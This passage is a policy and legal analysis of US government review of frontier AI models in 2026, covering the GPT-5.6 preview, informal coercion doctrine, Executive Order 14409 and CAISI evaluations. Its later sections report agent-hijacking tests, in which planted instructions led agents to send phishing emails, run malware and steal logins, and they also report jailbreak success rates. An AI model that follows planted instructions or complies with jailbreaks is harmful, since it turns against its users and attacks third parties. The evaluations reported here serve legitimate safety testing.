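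OpenAI's own tests gave officials some reason for concern. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* introduces three models, of which Sol is the most capable. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI judged it to be below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk.

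On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would begin with a limited preview because the government had asked for one, The Information reported. Altman also spoke that day with Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials, but Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Axios' source described the call more mildly, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

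The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 partners, a figure Quartz (2026) takes from Bloomberg. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose who they were. OpenAI gave different accounts of the government's part in choosing them. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, the company said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report a third version, in which OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. These accounts leave it unclear whether officials could veto a customer, which would have amounted to a small licensing system, or could only comment on names while OpenAI made the final decision.

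The preview also placed the same limits on Terra as on Sol, the strongest model, even though OpenAI describes Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber capability for all three models, which may be the reason. Or officials may have asked only about Sol, and OpenAI may have chosen to launch the three together.

OpenAI complied but publicly disagreed the same day. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

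CAISI then carried out further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

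The wider public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, but no existing customer lost a service, so in that respect the request did less damage than the order against Anthropic. However, the request was not always less restrictive. OpenAI began by giving about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 on the same day that Lutnick let more than 100 American organisations regain access to Mythos 5.

### When a request works as an order

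The main objection to informal requests is that a company may be unable to refuse an official who can punish it, and has no formal decision to appeal. Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, developed this argument in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He defines arm-twisting as an agency's threat to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit in order to get "voluntary" agreement to something it could not require directly.

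Noah (2008), in *The Little Agency That Could*, applies the argument to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA sends warning letters that accuse a company of a violation and give it a short time to respond. In the past, the agency also told drug and device makers that it had advised government purchasers to stop dealing with them in the meantime. The federal government is the largest buyer of prescription drugs in the country, so few manufacturers could risk resisting. When a company did sue, the FDA argued that the dispute was not ready for a court because the agency had not made a formal decision. Noah found only one case in which a court agreed to hear a challenge to such a purchasing freeze.

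Noah accepts that many of these threats are an easier way to reach goals that Congress has approved. He worries more that officials can use the same method to go beyond the law, because companies that depend on an agency's goodwill rarely complain. He cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had dropped potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. Some members of Congress warned against making policy from anecdotes about such retaliation. The survey measured fear rather than actual punishment, but fear is enough to make a company comply. Noah's later *Governance by the Backdoor* adds that even when an agency could have imposed a demand directly, making it informally deprives the company of procedural safeguards.

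The GPT-5.6 request is an unusually clear example of Noah's problem. A White House official told Axios that President Trump's June executive order bars any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. If so, officials used a request to get something very like the preclearance that the president had said they could not require. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan point out that customers and developers have no published criteria to consult and nowhere to appeal when a decision goes against them.

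American administrative law gives such a developer little help. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, courts review only "final" agency action. A telephone call asking a company to wait usually does not qualify, because it does not complete a formal decision or change anyone's legal rights. Some courts have become more willing to review informal steps. In 2023 a federal appeals court heard a challenge to an agency's withdrawal of a letter promising not to take enforcement action, but that agency had put its position in writing.

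Even a developer with a strong legal case may decide not to bring it. *Governance by Shakedown* (Pollack, 2026) argues that threats work because officials can do harm at once, while courts take months. Anthropic won an early court ruling against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, but months later the Pentagon still left it off the list of AI companies approved for classified networks. Pollack also describes eight law firms that saw the administration punish other firms and settled before it had targeted any of them. OpenAI had likewise just seen the Commerce Department shut down its main rival's newest models.

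Pollack's model only partly fits the GPT-5.6 case. In his account, officials use a power to extract concessions that have little to do with their stated reason, as when the administration invoked discrimination law to demand changes in how universities govern themselves. But officials asked OpenAI for a short delay and a limited set of users, which both directly address concerns about cyberattacks.

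### The constitutional line between persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade private parties to limit speech but forbids coercing them with threats. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but a major distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

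In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied this principle to a financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's cut back its business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that these facts, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. It asked whether a reasonable listener would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant evidence includes the official's power over the listener, the official's words and tone, any mention of consequences, and the listener's reaction.

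In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held that they lacked standing, which requires a person who sues to have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused particular removals or was likely to cause more. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

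In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) considers the line between persuasion and coercion "somewhat fictitious" because an official's power is always in the background, however polite the request. Courts also need access to private communications to see where persuasion ended. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 that the trial court described in the social media case. Fifty-one were emails, 14 were meetings and two were calls, and outsiders could not see most of them at the time.

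Several facts suggest that officials coerced OpenAI. Lutnick had shown he was willing to shut down a frontier model, and that order was still in force when he told OpenAI to get more approvals. Anthropic had also cooperated with officials before releasing Fable 5, so OpenAI could not assume that cooperation alone would protect it. OpenAI said openly that it disliked the arrangement and said it had agreed because this was the best path to a wide release. If OpenAI had felt free to refuse, it could have released the models that day. Doubts about Commerce's legal power over hosted models do not rule out coercion, since the Court found coercion in the Rhode Island case even though the commission had no power to punish anyone.

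Other facts suggest persuasion. The White House official said decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies" and that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI criticised the process publicly, and no reported punishment followed. The company also had its own reasons for caution. It wrote that benchmarks could not capture every way people might misuse the model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It had begun working with officials before the order against Anthropic. Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal" came in July, after OpenAI had agreed, so it cannot explain the company's decision.

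It is unclear exactly what Lutnick said on the telephone. No published account reports that he named a consequence if OpenAI refused, although *Vullo* does not require an explicit threat. The order against Anthropic was recent enough that OpenAI could reasonably have feared another one, so the request looks closer to coercion than the White House's statement suggests. A court would still need to know more about the conversation before finding a constitutional violation.

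It is also unclear who would bring such a case. OpenAI would have the best claim to standing because officials addressed the request to it, but it had a good working relationship to protect and got its release within two weeks. A customer excluded from the preview would run into the problem in *Murthy*, since OpenAI might have kept the preview small for its own reasons and left that customer out. Customer-by-customer approval could make the government's role easier to prove if a record showed that officials had objected to a particular customer. Once the models were on general sale, though, a court might find no restriction left to lift.

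### Whether releasing a model is speech

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect a developer only if the government is restricting speech. According to Combs, in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, treats AI as an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". He called the government's role in releases a "power grab". The free-speech case against release limits is that a model produces text for people to read, and that people have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. Blocking a whole model also stops harmless essays, translations and legal research. American courts are especially suspicious of restrictions that officials impose before publication.

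Courts have not settled whether this argument is right. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the ban targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A government lawyer could defend limits on GPT-5.6 in the same way, because officials were worried about the model's ability to attack computers and stated no objection to opinions in its output.

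AI models also differ from the software in those cases, whose source code programmers could read. Nobody reads billions of model weights to learn what a developer thinks, and OpenAI did not plan to publish them. The company has a stronger argument that the model's answers are speech, although no human writes them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If higher courts took that view, a developer under informal pressure would have to argue instead that officials had exceeded their statutory powers, and the lack of a final decision would again be an obstacle.

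### Making a request accountable

The best way to make a private request easier to check would be to put it in writing, perhaps in a one-page letter that sets out the concern, the tests behind it, what officials want, and whether they plan to do anything if the developer refuses. If officials said plainly that refusal would have no consequences, and kept to that, the request would be easier to defend as persuasion. Writing this down need not cause much delay. On 12 June, Anthropic received a formal letter on the same day as the first telephone calls.

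A time limit would keep a temporary request from turning into a permanent condition. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview began, but no published document committed the government to a date. If a request expired after a fixed period, officials who wanted more time would have to give new reasons, and the developer could plan around the date.

The request should also come from one named official with authority to speak for the whole government. OpenAI had dealt with two White House offices and other senior officials before Lutnick told it to get further approvals. One responsible official could have collected the agencies' objections and given the company a single answer. Congress could also question that official later.

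A government can delay disclosing a request until disclosure would no longer help attackers. Álvarez Ugarte proposes legally requiring officials to record their contacts with companies and disclose those records regularly, especially where informal pressure may harm other people's interests. After GPT-5.6's general release, the government could have published its request, the criteria for approving customers and a summary of the test results, without details of working attacks. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the models safer.

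## The case for voluntary review before release

Officials and OpenAI worked out the terms of the GPT-5.6 preview as they went along. A standing system of pre-release review could settle the timetable, the tests and who is responsible before anyone is worried about a particular model. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design such a system and made participation voluntary for developers.

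The administration argues that the government needs to see powerful models early. A developer is the first to learn what its new model can do. If the model is good at finding flaws in the software that hospitals and banks run, those organisations need time to patch before attackers get the same tool. The order therefore combines review with defensive work. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the strongest new models where appropriate.

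The administration also argues that mandatory licensing would slow American developers. The White House wrote in its fact sheet on the order that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Under a licensing system, every covered release has to wait for a decision, and a small testing office could create a backlog that would not affect Chinese developers. Officials may also get more through cooperation than compulsion, since a willing developer can lend its engineers and supply versions of a model that it would never sell.

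The fact sheet gives no estimate of how long licensing would delay a release. A compulsory 30-day review would cause no more delay than a voluntary one of the same length. If officials are still worried when the review ends, a licensing body could keep the model off the market, whereas under the order the developer can release it anyway. Voluntary review therefore depends on developers taking part and heeding what officials find. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short.

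### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

By June 2026 the government had almost two years' experience of voluntary testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that the memoranda had no legal force. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover the other frontier developers.

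CAISI brought in three of those developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. They may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes the tests more informative. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the tester learns that its refusal training works, but not what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it. CAISI can also test models after release, when it can study jailbreaks that nobody knew about earlier.

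The office taking on this work had just changed directors. Chris Fall followed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who lost the post after four days, according to Axios. The reviews also did not yet cover every developer. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

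### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign the executive order on 21 May with technology executives around him, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear catastrophe from AI, wanted the order. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

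Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft and summarised Politico's reporting on Sacks's objections. He reportedly said that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might become mandatory. Politico also reported the more mundane explanation that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

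The draft let developers give the government access up to 90 days before they released a model to other partners. An industry source told Axios that this might stop a company from sharing the model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. The source also questioned the Treasury's expertise in software vulnerabilities, which other agencies usually handle.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Bessent and Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. AI companies had complained that a 90-day window was too long for a fast-moving industry. But executives at several of the largest firms told officials that models were becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump accepted a 30-day window on 1 June and signed the order the next day, without a ceremony.

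Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The Treasury kept its leading role. The draft already contained the clause on mandatory licensing, so the final text added nothing to address Sacks's fear that voluntary review would become a requirement. The shorter window met the complaint about delay, but it gave testers a third of the time the draft had allowed.

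### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to build the system. They had to consult the White House cyber and science offices and the Commerce Department. Their first task was to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

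The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* takes it to cover the decision on each model as well, as most readers have. Under either reading, the test is based on what a model can do, whereas the 2023 reporting rule was based on the number of computing operations used to train it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this is a stronger basis for review than Biden's order, and that a later government could build a mandatory system on it.

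A developer starts the process by asking the government whether a model under development is covered. Asking is voluntary, and the order does not specify whether the NSA may designate a model that nobody has submitted.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for public release. Many press accounts, including WIRED's, describe the period as 30 days before public release, but Just Security points out that the text puts the release to trusted partners in between.

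Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms matter to a developer because a leak could expose its model's weights. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. The Federal Register text leaves the agencies to write the terms, and its final section says that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer seeking compensation for a leak would therefore need another legal basis, such as a contract.

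Defenders of the order most often cite the promise in Section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The clause rules out using this order to create such a body.

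The order does not stop an agency from restricting a model under other laws, and section 5 preserves departments' existing powers. The Commerce Department therefore did not breach the order when it shut off Anthropic's models ten days later, even if the shutdown was inconsistent with the order's promises of partnership. Just Security adds that Trump gave up little by disclaiming a licensing system, because he could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

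### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders know its contents through people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, attendees said that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

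This definition differs from the order in two ways. The order based coverage on cyber capabilities alone, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The order also did not distinguish between closed models, whose weights developers keep private, and open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

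The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds alone. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out the safeguards. Review before release is the government's only real chance to influence an open model. But the exemption spares small firms and academic groups a process they may lack the resources for, and Chinese developers of open models would probably ignore an American voluntary review anyway. The exemption does the least harm while open models remain weaker than closed ones. If an American open model crossed the NSA's threshold, exempting it would be much harder to justify.

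Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

According to the sources, the government would store the models it receives in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, with no single office in charge. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form.

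### One model's 30 days

Suppose an American company has nearly finished Heron, an imaginary closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and volunteers it for review. The company first asks whether Heron is covered. It cannot check this itself because the benchmark is classified and "state of the art" has no clear definition. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's answer, so the company may wait days or weeks before the 30 days begin. The company also has no stated way to challenge the answer.

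On day 1 the government gets access. The order does not specify whether this means a copy of Heron's weights or a connection to the company's servers, although the plan for secure storage suggests a copy. It also does not specify whether the company should remove Heron's safeguards first, as the CAISI agreements allow, or what the access is for. Officials might use the 30 days to look for holes in Heron's safeguards, or they might use Heron to find and patch flaws in government software, but they may not have time for both.

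By day 10, NSA testers think Heron could help attackers disable a common type of industrial control system, while another office thinks the risk is small. Neither the order nor the reports about the framework identify who settles the disagreement. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the company might not see the results. If it does, and retrains Heron to fix the problem, it is unclear whether the testers get more time to check the new version.

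On day 20 the company proposes three trusted partners: a bank, a hospital network and the UK AI Security Institute. Officials object to the British institute. The order directs the two sides to "collaborate" on the choice, but sets no criteria and no way to resolve a disagreement. Axios' sources did not know whether a foreign government could qualify.

After day 30, the company can give Heron to its partners. The order does not require officials to say whether Heron has passed, and does not specify whether they must delete their copy. It also sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, and Just Security notes that the public might never get Heron. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* interprets the order as leaving the developer in control of the release date, so the company could apparently put Heron on general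 sale on day 31.

Heron's owner would still not know whether the government would restrict the model later. No known part of the framework would protect Heron from an order like the one against Fable 5, which officials had reportedly helped test.

### Whether developers can refuse

A developer can skip the review without breaking any law or facing a penalty under the order. Senator Bernie Sanders complained on the day of the signing that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

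Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the opposite complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that a government has a licensing system if it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the Trump administration now does all three. He points to the Anthropic shutdown and to the GPT-5.6 preview, after which the press reported that OpenAI had a "green light" to launch. He calls the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model.

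Critics on the right have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knows, not even the administration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" to Lennett's publication.

Conner and the order's disclaimer can both be right. The disclaimer is about legal authority, and the order created no duty to get approval. Conner is concerned with what happens to a company that refuses, much as Noah was with the FDA.

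Conner's evidence is limited, however. The Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 request both came before the framework was finished, so they show how officials behaved without it. Commerce also was not punishing Anthropic for refusing review, since the company had taken part in testing. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

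Meta's position also counts against the strictest version of his argument. In late June, two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, even a company as large as Meta could remain outside the testing programme while officials urged it to join.

Companies also have their own reasons to volunteer. Just Security argues that the largest developers gain influence over the rules, a say in who gets early access and the prestige of government approval, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. OpenAI published its own policy paper on the day Trump signed the order. One of its executives told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations, so it probably needed little pressure to accept voluntary ones.

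The review could become harder to refuse even without threats. WilmerHale expects parts of the order to appear in government purchasing standards, contracts and guidance for regulated industries. A developer that sells to federal agencies might then have to take part to keep them as customers.

Conner's argument is most convincing for the few companies that build the strongest closed models. They have seen what Commerce can do and cannot easily tell which refusal would lead it to act. For developers of open or less advanced models, the review is voluntary in practice too, mainly because the framework does not cover them. Calling the system "licensing" may make it sound more orderly than it is. An ordinary licensing body publishes its conditions and issues decisions that applicants can challenge, and the August framework is not known to do either.

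Conner worries most that officials could abuse this freedom without anyone finding out. He imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the order does not prohibit it.

### Developments since August

News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to name any model that had completed a review under the August framework. Developers may have gone through reviews without announcing them. Without public examples, outsiders cannot yet judge whether 30 days is enough or tell whether officials have ever asked for longer.

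The White House does not appear to have announced any changes to the framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The administration has added a separate set of voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which relies on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not a signatory.

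The September text had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the listed commitments gives officials access to a model before its release.

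## The case for publishing findings without issuing orders

Voluntary review covers only developers that agree to take part, and the results usually stay between them and the government. But officials do not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. They can publish what they find and let others decide how to respond.

Publishing findings helps people who have to make decisions about a model but cannot test it properly themselves. A hospital that wants an AI agent to sort its email needs to know how easily a malicious message could take control of the agent. Rival developers can see whether their own safeguards are unusually weak. Legislators get evidence from someone who is not selling a model, and allied governments can compare it with their own findings. Because the government issues no order, customers keep their access and the developer still decides when to release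 its next model.

Outsiders can also check a published finding, as they did with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps that a tester that sells no models also found strong cyber capabilities.

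American export orders cannot keep a foreign model with downloadable weights offline, so publishing findings may be the most an American testing body can do. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had criticised the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, five weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that this caused the delay.

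### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required it to. The first came out on 30 September 2025 and covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains that CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

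DeepSeek's models did worse than the American models on almost every measure. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

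The finding on cost was weaker. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it based this on one American model, GPT-5-mini, which cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. CAISI tested copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the results are most useful to a company that plans to host a model itself. They do not cover the security of DeepSeek's app or any filters DeepSeek might add there.

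Lutnick announced the results by saying "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those results cannot support a conclusion about all foreign AI. CAISI was more careful in its report. According to MeriTalk, it included disclaimers that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that the measurements had known limitations.

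Politicians used the report to support restrictions they already wanted. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Tennessee had blocked DeepSeek on state devices months earlier, and its attorney general had warned the public. In August 2025, a letter to Lutnick from the Office of Senator Young (2025) had raised similar worries about R1's harmful output and DeepSeek's handling of data.

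The figures were also still being cited in June 2026, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated the "12 times more likely" result in *Red Lines* (2026), which argues that China's advanced AI is a serious threat to national security. By then the DeepSeek models behind that result were many months old, and CAISI was about to report a very different result for another Chinese developer.

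### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. CAISI compared it with the earlier DeepSeek models, GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss on eight benchmarks, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. It was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. Few people had downloaded the model after a month, so the report gave buyers early notice of it.

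In a more ambitious evaluation in May 2026, CAISI tried to measure how far China was behind the American frontier. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model trailed by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI (2026) attributes the difference largely to the choice of tests. The model did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and worse on others, including a programming test that CAISI had kept private so no developer could train on it.

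The eight-month estimate comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which students have not all answered the same questions. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Model *i* has an unknown capability θᵢ, task *j* has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then puts capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than nine times in ten.

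A single overall capability score hides large differences between subjects. V4 scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only an estimated 32% on difficult hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A buyer who wants help with chemistry and an official who worries about cyberattacks should draw different conclusions from the same report.

CAISI took two steps that made this evaluation more credible than the 2025 DeepSeek report. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look worst. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare them, a result that did not support the claim that American AI dominates.

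CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also reported mixed results. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, in overall capability. It probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws that OpenAI also used on GPT-5.6, it scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

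GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried, which makes the "12 times" figure a poor guide to Chinese models in general. Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI said it tested only jailbreaks by prompting, not the removal of safeguards from the weights.

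Later that month CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to post the weights. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

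*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was done quickly, but its testing was limited. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests, so K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error. The report also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, compared with the 21.4% CAISI had published two weeks earlier. Small differences in setup could explain the gap, but a gap of this size matters when readers compare models that score within a few points of each other.

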